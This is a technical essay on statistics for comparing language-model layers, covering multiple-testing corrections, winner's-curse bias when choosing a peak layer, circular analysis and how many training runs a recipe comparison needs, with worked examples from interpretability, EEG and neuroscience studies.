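The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The researcher finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05*k*/32, and declares those *k* results significant. Suppose ten layers around the peak have p-values between 0.0065 and 0.015. The tenth threshold is 0.0156, so all ten pass, although none would pass with Bonferroni or Holm.

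Winkler, Taylor and colleagues (2024) explain in *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* that the method remains valid if the tests are positively dependent, which roughly means that a false positive at one layer does not make significant results at other layers less likely. Positive dependence is plausible for neighbouring layers. A version by Benjamini and Yekutieli does not need this assumption, but it divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/32, or about 4.1, and no layer here would be significant at those thresholds.

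The claim determines which error rate to control. If a paper claims that the models differ at layer 14, or at any layer, one false positive makes it wrong, so the family-wise error rate is appropriate. The false discovery rate suits a search for candidates to study further. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses it to select 129 features from a large pool. The paper suggests reporting that at most 10% of them are false positives, but the guarantee is only that this share averages at most 10% over many repetitions of the study. When layers are strongly correlated, false positives occur in groups, so the share in any one study can be far from that average.

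The guarantee also does not apply to subsets of the results. Suppose 20 layers correctly show a stronger representation under recipe A and one layer wrongly shows a weaker one. Only one of the 21 discoveries is false, but it is the only one that reports weakening, so all the discoveries in that direction are false. Winkler and colleagues found that error rates in one direction could approach 100% in such situations. A paper that reports strengthening in early layers and weakening in late ones should therefore control the family-wise error rate or treat the two directions as separate families.

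### The max-statistic permutation test

Bonferroni has to allow for the worst case, so it is too strict when layers are correlated. The max-statistic permutation test, which goes back to Westfall and Young (1993), takes the correlation from the data. For two checkpoints, it works as follows:

1. Average the score differences within each prompt at every layer, which gives a table with one row per prompt and one column per layer.
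2. For each layer, divide the mean difference by its standard error to get *t*.
3. Toss a coin for each prompt. If it lands heads, reverse the sign of the whole row, at all 32 layers.
4. Recalculate *t* at every layer and record only the largest absolute value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, say 9,999 times.
6. For each layer, count how many of the recorded maxima are at least as large as its observed |*t*|. The corrected p-value is (count + 1)/10,000.

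Reversing a row amounts to swapping the labels "A" and "B" for that prompt. The last step adds one because the original labelling is one of the possible labellings. Adding one also limits how small the p-value can be. *Refit the Probe* (2026) notes that its own tests, which use 500 random comparisons, cannot produce a p-value below about 0.002. Step 2 divides by the standard error because activations often grow with depth, and the layers with the largest numbers would otherwise supply nearly all the maxima.

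Using the same relabelling at every layer preserves the correlation between layers. If a prompt's differences at layers 10 and 11 are *a* and *b*, reversing both leaves their product unchanged, since (−*a*)(−*b*) = *ab*. The covariance between layers is computed from these products. If the team randomly relabelled each layer separately, about half the products would change sign and the covariance would average zero. The relabelled layers would then behave as if they were independent, and the test would lose its advantage over Bonferroni.

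With a correlation of 0.9 between all layers, the max-statistic test is equivalent to a threshold of about 0.011 for each layer, seven times the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0016, so the peak layer passes with a p-value of 0.0065. The max-statistic test does not always have this advantage over Bonferroni on real data. In one experiment, Robbani replaced the activations representing one demographic group with another's, one layer at a time, and measured whether the model's survey answers moved towards the second group's real answers. There were 12 pairs of groups for each kind of group, so Robbani could try all 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of signs. The strongest effect, at layer 11, had a p-value of 0.0020 as a single test and 0.066 as the best of 32 layers, which is nearly the same as the 0.064 that Bonferroni would have given.

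The experiment also shows that correcting for layers does not make up for using the wrong unit of analysis. Each pair of groups came with 20 questions. When Robbani treated all 240 answers as separate units, four of the six kinds of group had a significant layer even after the max-statistic correction, but none did when the pair was the unit. Likewise, the running example's original token-level p-value of 0.00006 would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction, at 0.002. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) corrects across layers but shuffles word labels among tokens pooled from all its texts, so its p-values are probably too small if neighbouring tokens are correlated.

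A significant result at one layer should not depend on whether the models differ at other layers. This requires subset pivotality, which means that the test statistics for layers without a difference have the same joint distribution whether or not other layers have one. The condition is reasonable when the researcher fixes the list of layers beforehand. *GLOW* (2026), a method for brain images, builds the regions it tests from the data, and in its own simulations the condition failed when effects were strong. A team that grouped layers into "early" and "late" after seeing the differences could have the same problem.

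### What may be exchanged

A permutation test is valid only when the labels it shuffles would be interchangeable if the claim were false, so the right way to shuffle them depends on the claim.

| Claim | What to relabel | What to keep together |
|---|---|---|
| These two checkpoints differ | which checkpoint produced which scores, separately for each prompt | all tokens and layers of the prompt |
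| The two recipes differ | which recipe each training run came from | all prompts, tokens and layers of the run |
| A probe can read a property from one model | which texts have the property, refitting the probe each time | all layers of the text |

If the claim is about two particular trained models, a permutation test should make the same random label swap for all prompts that share a template. A claim about the training recipes needs more than one run per recipe, because with one run each, swapping the two labels only reverses the sign of the gap. *Refit the Probe* tests the two kinds of claim separately. It tests whether a direction matters within a model by comparing the effect of removing that direction with the effect of removing random ones. To test whether a component of the architecture matters, it compares separately trained models, including eight with the component and four without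 it on one of its tasks.

### When several adjacent layers agree

A chance fluctuation at layer 10 is still largely present at layer 11, so runs of significant layers also appear in noise. An effect at several layers in a row is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the layers were independent, though researchers sometimes cite such a run to dismiss the problem of testing multiple layers.

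Researchers often use the same reasoning to find the depth at which a model starts to represent something. They take the start of the first run of three layers above the threshold. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues tried this rule on simulated data with 65 stages and a weak signal that started at stage 20. With independent noise, the rule placed the onset at stage 22. When they gave neighbouring stages a correlation of 0.9, it placed the onset at stage 1. Resampling the data did not clearly reveal the problem, because every resample returned an onset. Requiring a run of five stages gave the correct onset of 20, but the interval around it still ran from 0 to 22.

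The 19-stage error comes from a single simulated curve, so the shuffled labels from the protein model are better evidence. The three-layer rule found an onset in 12 to 17% of those shuffled datasets, although none contained a signal. With 48 independent layers, it would find one about 0.6% of the time. The five-layer rule found one in 4 to 7% of the datasets, close to the intended 5%. The right run length depends on the number of layers and how correlated they are, so five won't suit every model. Researchers can find the right length for their own model with the same procedure, again using the same shuffled labels at every layer within each dataset. Shuffling separately at each layer would make long runs look much rarer than they are.

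In the real data, the probes found pocket information at the first block for every group of proteins, so the onset could not distinguish the groups. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues reported this null result and did not redefine their planned measure.

Treating layers as independent data points is a related mistake. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) correlates layer number with probe score and reports p-values as low as 0.0000004. Such a p-value is valid only if the layers vary independently around the trend. A score that drifts randomly from one layer to the next will often correlate strongly with depth.

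### Cluster-based tests and where an effect begins

A cluster-based permutation test is a valid way to use agreement between neighbouring layers as evidence. The researcher marks every layer whose *t* exceeds a cutoff, groups adjacent marked layers into clusters, and adds up the *t* values in each. Repeating these steps on each relabelled dataset gives a distribution of the largest cluster sum, and an observed cluster is significant if its sum exceeds 95% of those values. A moderate difference spread over ten layers can pass this test even if no single layer would pass a Bonferroni-corrected one.

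The p-value applies to the whole cluster, so a significant cluster from layer 12 to layer 21 does not show that the difference begins at layer 12, or that it exists at layer 15. Knieper, Müller-Voggel and colleagues (2026) add in *A unified framework for spatially resolved cortical activation analysis* that the test does not estimate the effect's size.

Correcting the p-values at each layer does not solve the onset problem either, as Rousselet (2024) argues in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*. An onset is a change from no effect to an effect. A significant result at layer 12 and a non-significant one at layer 11 do not establish such a change, just as Bayram's significant and non-significant results did not show that OLMo-2 and LLaMA-2 differ. In Rousselet's simulations of brain recordings, an algorithm that explicitly searches for a change point estimated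 onsets better than any of the point-by-point tests, which are analogous to testing layer by layer. It may not do as well on 32 layers, a much shorter series than a typical brain recording.

### The cost in power

These corrections make real effects harder to detect. With Bonferroni over 32 layers, keeping an 80% chance of detecting a given difference at a given layer requires about twice as many prompts as a single test. The max-statistic test requires about one and a half times as many if the layers correlate at 0.9. Prompts are usually easy to add, so this is a minor burden for a claim about checkpoints, but it is a serious one for a claim about recipes because the extra observations are training runs.

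A researcher can avoid having to correct for many layers by testing only one, chosen in advance. For example, Robbani's uncorrected p-value of 0.0020 for layer 11 is defensible because an earlier analysis, using a different measurement, had already singled out that layer. The result also survives a correction for the 12 tests that Robbani ran at layers fixed in this way. Had Robbani found layer 11 only by searching all 32, the corrected p-value would have been 0.066. Readers have to trust that the researcher chose the layer before testing it, which is easier if the choice was publicly registered. Testing only one layer can also miss an effect in another.

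Averaging the difference over all layers also leaves a single test, and does not require guessing the right layer. It works well for effects spread across many layers but can miss those confined to a few. In the 1,000-prompt example, with a correlation of 0.9, a gap of 0.04 at every layer would give a *z* of about 2.9 for the average. The same gap at only four layers would give a *z* of about 0.4. Gaps in opposite directions would cancel out.

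For a claim about the shape of the depth profile, the researcher can fix one weighted combination of layers, so no correction for the number of layers is necessary. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) does this to test whether a model saw a benchmark during training, comparing probe accuracy across depth with a baseline profile. Other uncertainties remain, however. The paper's one significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 after Braun allowed for uncertainty in the baseline.

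## Choosing the peak layer after seeing the results

In the 1,000-prompt example, the peak gap of 0.04 can remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of layers, but 0.04 is probably an overestimate. A layer can show the largest gap partly because chance raised its estimate. Correcting the p-value accounts for the search across layers but doesn't change the estimate.

### Circular analysis without multiple testing

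Circular analysis, also called double dipping, means using the same data both to choose what to measure and to measure it. The noise that influenced the choice then counts as part of the effect. Circular analysis was central to a dispute in brain imaging over inflated correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

Circular analysis and multiple testing often occur together, but each can occur alone. A team that tests 32 layers and reports all 32 gaps has a multiple-testing problem but no circularity, because it did not select which layers to report. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe the opposite case. Researchers record a group of neurons before and after a manipulation and find no overall change. They then split the neurons by their activity in the first recording and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones quieter. Noise alone would produce this pattern, because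 a neuron that happened to be unusually quiet the first time will tend to be closer to its average the second time. A multiple-testing correction would not help, because there is only one test. An interpretability researcher could make the same mistake by sorting prompts by their score in the base model and reporting that fine-tuning raised the low scores and lowered the high ones.

### The size of the bias

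If the two models do not differ at any of the 32 layers and the errors at different layers are independent, each measured gap is a random draw with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one standard error. The largest of 32 such draws is on average 2.07 standard errors above zero. (If the team takes the largest gap in either direction, its average size is about 2.3 standard errors.) With the original 200 prompts, the standard error is 0.033, so noise alone would produce an average peak gap of about 0.068, which is larger than the 0.04 the team reported.

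Correlation between the layers' errors shrinks the bias. If every pair of layers has correlation ρ, each layer's error is the sum of a part common to all layers, which has a fraction ρ of the variance, and a separate part, which has the remaining 1 − ρ. The common part averages zero over repeated studies, and it doesn't affect which layer is the peak because it moves all the layers up or down together. Only the separate parts cause bias, so the average excess at the peak is 2.07 × √(1 − ρ) standard errors.

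| Correlation between layers | Excess in standard errors | Excess with 200 prompts | Excess with 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 | 0.068 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 0.048 | 0.022 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The excess is the same if the models really differ by an equal amount at every layer. With 1,000 prompts and a correlation of 0.9, a measured peak of 0.04 would then suggest a true gap of about 0.03. The excess is smaller if the true gap is clearly largest at one layer, because the other layers rarely have a larger measured gap.

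Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The highest of several noisy scores has usually been raised by chance, and it tends to fall when measured again. A significance threshold has a similar effect even with a single layer. If the true gap is 0.02 and the standard error is 0.0147, only measured gaps above 0.029 are significant, so every significant result in the right direction overstates the effect by at least 44%.

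### Flat profiles and unstable peaks

If many layers are almost equally good, tiny errors determine which one scores highest. The peak score may then be nearly right even though its location means little.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for deception at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and they chose layer 12, the earlier of two layers with a perfect score. They chose layer 19 for sycophancy and layer 20 for awareness of high stakes, and they suggest that probes detect more complex behaviours best at later layers. But for deception, layer 12 outscored layer 20 by at most 0.004.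 To support the claim about depth, they would need to compare how AUROC varies across all layers for each behaviour.

Probe accuracy can plateau over many layers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) found that it stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76 of a 70-billion-parameter model.

### How much it matters in real studies

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect of choosing a layer on test data. EEG is the electrical activity that electrodes pick up at the scalp, and the study covers six models built to process it. The researchers tested each model on three datasets, both trained and with random weights as a control, which gives 36 cases. In each case they fitted a probe at every internal stage of the model. They picked the stage *ŝ* with the best score on validation data, which is separate from the test data, and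 calculated

selection penalty = (highest test score at any stage) − (test score at *ŝ*)

Choosing the stage on test data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. It also changed conclusions about where information is located, including the common claim that an intermediate layer is more informative than the output layer. If the peak is chosen by test score, the gap (peak score minus output score) can't be negative, because the output is one of the candidates. When Jeon and colleagues chose the stage on validation data instead, 9 of the 36 gaps went from positive to below −0.01. For LuMamba on an Alzheimer's disease dataset, the gap went from +0.006 to −0.139. In 11 cases an intermediate stage still beat the output.

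The bias in the peak is probably smaller than 0.034 on average, because the penalty also includes the loss when the stage chosen on validation data really is worse. Most of the penalty comes from the Alzheimer's dataset, which has only 159 test recordings, from four people. The average penalty is 0.075 on that dataset, compared with 0.016 and 0.011 on the other two, which have 1,152 and 2,600 test recordings.

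*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found a similar dependence on sample size across 2,047 tabular datasets. Choosing among models by their test scores raised the reported AUROC by 0.040 on average, with an increase in 92% of the datasets. The part of the increase due to noise shrank in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the sample size. Some of the increase remained even with 100,000 rows, because some models really were better. Likewise, with enough prompts, the layer with the highest score will usually be one of the layers that really are best.

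Studies of language models often have much more data than EEG studies, and the bias seems to be smaller. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, probed for signs that a model is about to predict the next token badly, beyond what its output confidence already reveals. Carmichael shortlisted layers using one probe per layer, then fitted seven new probes at each shortlisted layer and reported the layer with the best average. The top three layers differed by less than 0.015 in every model tested. Carmichael treats this as a limit on the bias, but all three layers were selected for scoring high, so luck may have raised all of their scores. With 32 independent and equally good layers, the top three would typically lie within 0.67 standard errors of each other, while the peak would be 2.07 standard errors too high, so the bias could be about three times the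 spread.

Carmichael's check on separate test text is more convincing. Nine of 12 models scored lower on it than on the validation text, as one would expect from selection, but the average absolute change was only 4.3% and the models' ranking stayed the same. Selection cannot explain the main contrast, because Qwen 2.5 3B scored 0.263 on the validation text and 0.255 on the test text, while Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.091 on both. The peak's location was less stable than its height. In the 12-layer GPT-2, the best layer was 8 in the standard analysis and 11 in a check with 20 probes, although the score changed only from 0.288 to 0.282. In the two larger Llama models, the reported peaks are at layers 0 and 1, and Carmichael notes that each is just the highest point of a flat profile.

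Even a precisely measured location can depend on how researchers define the effect. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) tried to reproduce a method that finds attention heads associated with socially biased answers. The original work had reported that these heads are concentrated in late layers. Alam found that they tended to be earlier than chance would predict in two models. Their average layer was 11.7 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 13.5 by chance, and 13.7 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 15.5 by chance. None of the eight combinations of model, definition and labelling rule that Alam tried showed a late concentration.

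Noise in Alam's replication is unlikely to explain its failure, because the head scores from two halves of the data agreed closely (reliability above 0.95). The failure also doesn't show that the original peak was due to chance, since Alam used 60 questions instead of 2,516 and labelled answers differently. But the original description leaves one vector in the formula undefined, and two reasonable readings of it selected sets of ten heads that shared only two. Trying both readings and reporting the clearer result would be another form of selection, and using more prompts would not correct for it.

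### Choosing the layer with the largest gap

The team chose the layer where the two models differ most, which makes the bias as large as possible because the team then reports that same difference. EEG researchers have made the same kind of choice with time windows. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* cites an early study whose windows "were chosen after inspection of difference waves" (one condition's recording minus the other's), and commends the study for being open about this. Researchers often alternate for months between looking at their data and testing them, until they no longer know which came first.

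### Choosing a separate best layer for each model

Many studies instead compare each model at its own best layer, as Sinha and colleagues did with their preference-tuned models. If both models have the same number of layers, the same noise and equally flat profiles across layers, the two biases cancel on average. Otherwise the comparison favours one model. Suppose a probe's true AUROC is 0.80 at all 32 layers of model A, while in model B it is 0.80 at one layer and far lower elsewhere. With independent errors and a standard error of 0.02, A's measured peak will average about 0.84 and B's about 0.80, even though both true peaks are 0.80.

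The EEG results show such an asymmetry. The selection penalty averaged 0.047 for trained models and 0.021 for models with random weights, so choosing every model's best stage on test data would have exaggerated the benefit of training by 0.026 on average.

Picking the highest-scoring layer also favors deeper models, because they have more layers to pick from. The expected maximum of 12 independent draws is 1.63 standard errors above the mean, and that of 48 draws is 2.23. An early version of the analysis in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) took the best of every fourth layer, so deeper models had more candidates. The final version probes 12 evenly spaced layers in every model and chooses among them on separate data. The bias this avoided was only 0.001 to 0.019 per task and was mostly no larger in deeper models, so it did not explain the paper's findings about scale.

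### Fitting a direction in one model and testing it in another

A researcher may fit a probe direction in model A, apply it to both models, and report that model B has less of the property. This comparison has two separate problems.

One problem is circularity, which comes from testing a direction on the same prompts used to fit it. Suppose neither model represents the property. The researcher takes 100 prompts with the property and 100 without, and fits a direction in model A by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. If the activations have 4,096 dimensions with independent noise of standard deviation 1, this direction separates the two groups in model A by √(2 × 4,096/100), or about 9 standard deviations, because it was fitted to the noise in those 200 activations. The same direction barely separates the groups in model B, whose noise is different. Real activations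 vary mainly along far fewer dimensions, and two related models share some of their noise, so the effect is usually smaller. Testing both models on new prompts removes it.

Testing on new prompts doesn't help if B represents the property just as strongly but in a slightly different direction. If the two models' directions have a cosine similarity of *c*, A's direction picks up only a fraction *c* of B's separation. The smaller Olmo base model's direction has a similarity of 0.72 with those of its later training stages, so an equally strong representation in the base model would look 28% weaker when measured along a later stage's direction. For two models trained from scratch with different seeds, the directions may not correspond at all.

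The same ambiguity arises when brain researchers define a region in one group and test it in another. Suppose they define the language region as wherever healthy people are most active during a language task, then compare stroke patients with the same healthy people in that region. Noise gives the healthy group an advantage, which a second scan would remove. But patients whose language processing has moved to neighbouring tissue would still appear to have lost it. *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia* (Wilson and Schneck, 2020) reviewed 86 aphasia studies whose central question is whether such reorganisation happens, and counted problematic definitions of regions as a limitation of a study.

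Researchers comparing models A and B can fit a direction in each and test both directions in both models. If each model looks weaker along the other's direction than along its own, the representation has probably rotated. If B looks weaker than A along both directions, the representation has probably weakened in B.

### Remedies and their costs

**Fixing the layer in advance** removes the selection altogether, but the chosen layer may be a poor one. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that always using the last layer of GPT-2 Small or BERT-base gave an AUROC 0.9 to 6.0 points lower (on a scale of 100) than using the best layer, although some of that difference may be selection bias. The best depth varied with the model and the kind of bias. A fixed layer makes little difference when performance is similar across layers. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*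 (2026), the layer used was within 0.006 AUROC of the best in every case.

**Selection on separate prompts.** The team could choose the layer using 500 of its 1,000 prompts and measure the gap on the other 500, keeping prompts from the same template together. The estimate would be unbiased for those two checkpoints, but its standard error would rise from 0.0147 to 0.021. Even if the gap stayed at 0.04, the p-value would be 0.054. The selection prompts must also resemble those in the final test. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the standard validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two probes. At those layers, both probes performed weakly or near chance on most evaluations. The paper's main results use layers 22 and 36.

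In **nested cross-validation**, the researcher divides the prompts into, for example, five parts and measures the gap on each part at the layer that looked best in the other four. Every prompt contributes to the estimate, but none helps to choose the layer at which it is measured. If the five choices differ, the average describes the selection procedure and not any particular layer. Near-ties can make the result unstable whenever researchers use validation data to choose the layer. For one EEG model, Jeon and colleagues found that training improved the probe's score by 0.011 in one run of the analysis and 0.104 in another, because the runs selected different stages with almost equal validation scores. Standard errors also need care because the parts share training data. In Roth's tests of ordinary cross-validation, intervals calculated in the usual way had only 55% coverage when they should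 have had 95%.

**A criterion blind to the difference.** The team can choose the layer where the average of the two models' scores is highest, then test the difference there. Selection does no harm if, in the absence of an effect, the result is statistically independent of the criterion. For the sum and the difference of two scores,

Cov(*A* + *B*, *A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) − Var(*B*)

which is zero when the two models' scores are equally variable. If A's scores vary more, a layer with a high average will tend to be one where A was lucky, and the bias returns. Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, give simulations and a formal treatment of this approach for brain recordings. Even when it works, it protects only the difference. As *Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) measures replay in both animals and humans* explains, each measure correlates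 with the sum, so the separate scores at the chosen layer are still biased. The layer where both models represent a property most strongly may also not be where they differ.

Choosing the layer for both models or methods using results from only one can favour that one. Bajwa and Poesio chose their layers with one type of probe and then compared it with another type at those layers. They acknowledge that this mildly favours the first type.

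**Selective inference** uses all the data both to choose the layer and to test it, but calculates the p-value given that this layer won. Suppose the peak layer has a *z* of 2.7 and the runner-up has 2.5. If the layers are independent, the winner had to exceed 2.5 to be chosen, so the one-sided p-value is the chance of exceeding 2.7 divided by the chance of exceeding 2.5, or 0.56. With a runner-up at 1.5, it would be 0.052. The method therefore has little power when several independent layers are nearly tied. If all the layers correlate at 0.9, a lead of 0.2 is much less likely to arise by chance, and the p-value is about 0.014. The researcher has to know the correlations to calculate it.

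Reporting the whole depth curve avoids selecting a layer, and a max-statistic permutation test can provide error bands. But this gives no single number to quote, and readers may pick out the peak themselves. *The Reference Matters* (2026), which probes weights instead of activations, summarises the curve over the central 70% of layers by its median, its minimum and the share of layers where one method beats the other. It uses this range because accuracy falls off towards both ends. Choosing the range after seeing the results is still selection, though milder than choosing a single peak.

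### Why held-out prompts are not enough for a claim about recipes

Held-out prompts remove only the part of the selection bias that comes from the prompts. The measured gap at layer *l* is

gap*ₗ* = δ*ₗ* + *uₗ* + *eₗ*

where δ*ₗ* is the average effect of the recipe, *uₗ* is the chance variation of these two training runs, and *eₗ* is the error from using a finite sample of prompts. New prompts change only *eₗ*.

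Suppose the recipes have no effect at any layer, *u* has a standard deviation of 0.03, and *e* has a standard deviation of 0.0147, as it does with 1,000 prompts. If layers are independent, the largest of the 32 gaps will average 2.07 × √(0.03² + 0.0147²), or 0.069. About 81% of the variance comes from the training runs, so on 1,000 new prompts the gap at the chosen layer will still average about 0.056, nearly four standard errors from zero. The replication would correctly show that the two checkpoints differ at that layer. But the team chose the layer partly because of random variation in these two runs, and in new runs of the same recipes the gap there would average zero.

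To remove this part of the bias, the team has to choose the layer on different training runs from those it measures, which requires more than one run per recipe. *EBA-related body-preferring responses in the occipitotemporal cortex measured with functional near-infrared spectroscopy* did the equivalent with 60 people, measuring brain activity by shining light through the skull. It chose each person's sensor positions from the responses of the other 59. A team can likewise set aside one run of each recipe, choose the layer on the remaining runs, measure the gap in the pair it set aside, and repeat this for every pair.

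## How many training runs stand behind the comparison

A team needs at least two training runs of each recipe to choose a layer on some runs and measure the gap on others. It also needs repeated runs to make any claim about the recipes themselves, because all the tokens, prompts and layers measured in one run share that run's chance deviation, and only another run has an independent deviation.

This argument's only empirical premise is that the average probe score varies between runs of the same recipe. If every run of a recipe gave the same score, one run would be enough.

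Neuroscientists face the same problem when they measure several cells from each animal. The Transmitter's *Sounding the alarm on pseudoreplication*, an interview with Constantinos Eleftheriou and Peter Kind, gives the example of two groups of three mice, with six cells from each mouse. Treating the 36 cells as independent can give a p-value of 0.05 when the correct value is 0.33. The two values are consistent if cells from the same mouse correlate at about 0.5. Most of the increase then comes from the larger standard error, and the rest from estimating the spread from only six animals. Eleftheriou and Kind's team checked 645 mouse studies of neurological disorders and found this error in at least one figure in more than half of them. If a training run corresponds to a mouse and prompts to its cells, the team in the running example has the equivalent of one mouse per group.

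### The run term and the prompt term

Let σ be the standard deviation of the average score between runs of one recipe, and τ the standard deviation across prompts of the difference between the recipes. With *R* runs per recipe and *k* prompts that all the models share,

variance of the gap = 2σ²/*R* + τ²/*k*

The run term has a factor of two because each recipe contributes its own run variation. It does not contain *k*, so adding prompts cannot reduce it.

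In the running example, τ² is 0.216. Suppose σ is 0.03 for each run, so the gap between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.03 × √2, or 0.042. (In the held-out prompts example, 0.03 was the standard deviation of the gap itself.) With one run per recipe and 200 prompts, the standard error is √(0.0018 + 0.0011), or 0.054, and the gap of 0.04 has a *z* of 0.7. Ten times as many prompts would raise *z* only to 0.9, and an unlimited number would raise it to 0.94. Ten runs per recipe with 2,000 prompts would raise it to 2.4.

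If a team ignores variation between training runs, adding prompts can make it more likely to report a difference between recipes that doesn't exist. Suppose two recipes have the same average effect, and the team correctly averages within prompts but has only one run of each recipe. It will find a significant difference 23% of the time with 200 prompts, 64% with 2,000 and 88% with 20,000. Nearly all of these findings reflect real differences between the two checkpoints, but those differences come from run-to-run variation rather than the recipes.

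A mixed model estimates both kinds of variation at once. For run *r* of recipe *g* on prompt *p*, it has the form

score = recipe*g* + run*gr* + prompt*p* + (recipe × prompt)*gp* + residual

The run effects have variance σ². The prompt effects cancel when every run sees the same prompts. The fourth term allows the difference between recipes to vary by prompt. Without it, the results would apply only to the study's own prompts. The residual includes variation specific to each run on particular prompts, which averages out over runs as well as prompts, so a fixed τ²/*k* slightly overstates the error when there are many runs. With one run per recipe, the recipe effect and the run effect always occur together, so no software can separate them.

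Kind recommends mixed models and reports that they have slightly reduced the number of animals the lab uses. Researchers comparing recipes should not expect the same reduction in training runs. If each run belongs to one recipe and all runs see the same fixed prompts, the mixed model's test of the recipe effect is the same as a t-test on the run averages. The model is more useful when runs have unequal amounts of data or share an ancestor. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) includes an analysis of 312 training runs that branched off from 27 earlier ones. The model gives each earlier run its own random intercept, so branches from the same ancestor do not count as fully independent.

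### From 64 subsamples to three runs

The conclusion of one activation study changed completely with the unit of analysis. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture of both. For each layer and checkpoint, they recorded the activation at the last token of each of 250 prompts, which gave a cloud of 250 points. Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud by connecting all points closer together than some distance, increasing that distance, and recording when clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in. The researchers summarised each cloud's shape in 41 numbers.

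The researchers drew 64 random subsamples of 160 points from each cloud to see how much the results depended on the prompts. Two such subsamples share 102 points on average. When they treated the 64 as independent, they got p-values far below 0.05 for differences between the objectives at the end of training. They present this result as a warning about pseudoreplication and average the 64 subsamples into one before drawing conclusions.

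The researchers had one training run for each of three objectives: helpful, harmless, and mixed. Their measure of separation, *U*, adds up the squared distances between each pair of objectives at every checkpoint. A permutation test shuffles the objective labels among the runs and recalculates *U*. With one run per objective, shuffling only renames the three curves, so the distances between them stay the same and every shuffle gives the observed *U*. The researchers therefore report the p-value as undefined.

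They then trained three of the models with three seeds per objective, or nine runs per model, and saved checkpoints at short intervals early in training. The p-values for separation between objectives in this early window were 0.998 for TinyLlama-1.1B, 0.92 for Gemma-3-1B and 0.93 for Mistral-7B. The objectives were no further apart than randomly chosen groups of runs.

If the runs were interchangeable, all three p-values would reach 0.92 in only about one study in 2,000. A likely explanation for such high values is that the researchers used the same seeds for every objective. Runs with the same seed begin from the same weights, so they probably resemble each other early on. The true grouping includes each seed once per objective, while most random groupings distribute the seeds unevenly, which pushes the groups further apart. A test that shuffled the objectives only within each seed would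 be more sensitive, so this test's failure to find a difference in the early window does not show that the objectives have the same effect.

The extra seeds cover only the early window, so they provide no evidence about the end of training, where Malhotra and colleagues conclude that the objectives mainly separate. For the most separated pair of objectives in Gemma, they report differences of one to two standard deviations on a few features. Both the pair and the features stood out in the same data used to measure these differences. The confidence intervals cannot include variation between runs, because each objective has only one run at the end of training. The separation is therefore a finding about particular checkpoints, and continuing the nine runs to the end would test whether it holds for the objectives.

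The same seeds are much better evidence for another of the study's claims, that the shape of the cloud changes most in a short burst early in fine-tuning. In Gemma, the burst peaked near step 20, and the curve was nearly the same in all nine runs. The curves for TinyLlama and Mistral also hardly varied between seeds.

### The smallest p-value that a few runs allow

A permutation test cannot give a p-value smaller than the share of relabellings that produce the most extreme result. There are 9!/(3!)³ = 1,680 ways to split nine runs into three labelled groups of three, and Malhotra and colleagues give 1/1681, or about 0.0006, as the smallest p-value their test can reach. But *U* adds up all three distances between groups, so it does not depend on which group is called "helpful". Each grouping appears six times among the 1,680 labellings with the same *U*, which leaves 280 distinct groupings.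 The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 1/280, or 0.0036. The difference does not matter for a p-value of 0.92, but it could for a study that planned to correct for testing many layers.

In a two-sided test of two recipes, swapping the recipe names reverses the sign of the gap but not its size, so the smallest possible p-value is two divided by the number of ways to split the runs between the recipes.

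| Runs per recipe | Ways to split the runs | Smallest p-value, separate seeds | Smallest p-value, paired seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

Laubrock's fine-tuning experiment had three seeds in each condition, so a permutation test between two of the conditions could not have reached 0.05 however large the effect.

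The last column applies when the runs come in pairs, for instance because both recipes start from the same weights. The test may then swap labels only within a pair, which gives 2*ᴿ* relabellings, so a significant result requires at least six pairs. Pairing can still be worthwhile, because if the scores of paired runs correlate at *r*, the run term shrinks from 2σ²/*R* to 2σ²(1 − *r*)/*R*. But using the same seed number for two recipes does not guarantee a high *r*, especially when the recipes use different data.

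Testing more layers does not raise the smallest p-value a max-statistic permutation test can reach, because each relabelling of the runs applies to all layers at once. With four runs per recipe, that minimum is 0.029 whether the test covers one layer or 32. A Bonferroni correction for 32 layers would require a p-value of 0.0016, which a permutation test can reach only with at least seven runs per recipe.

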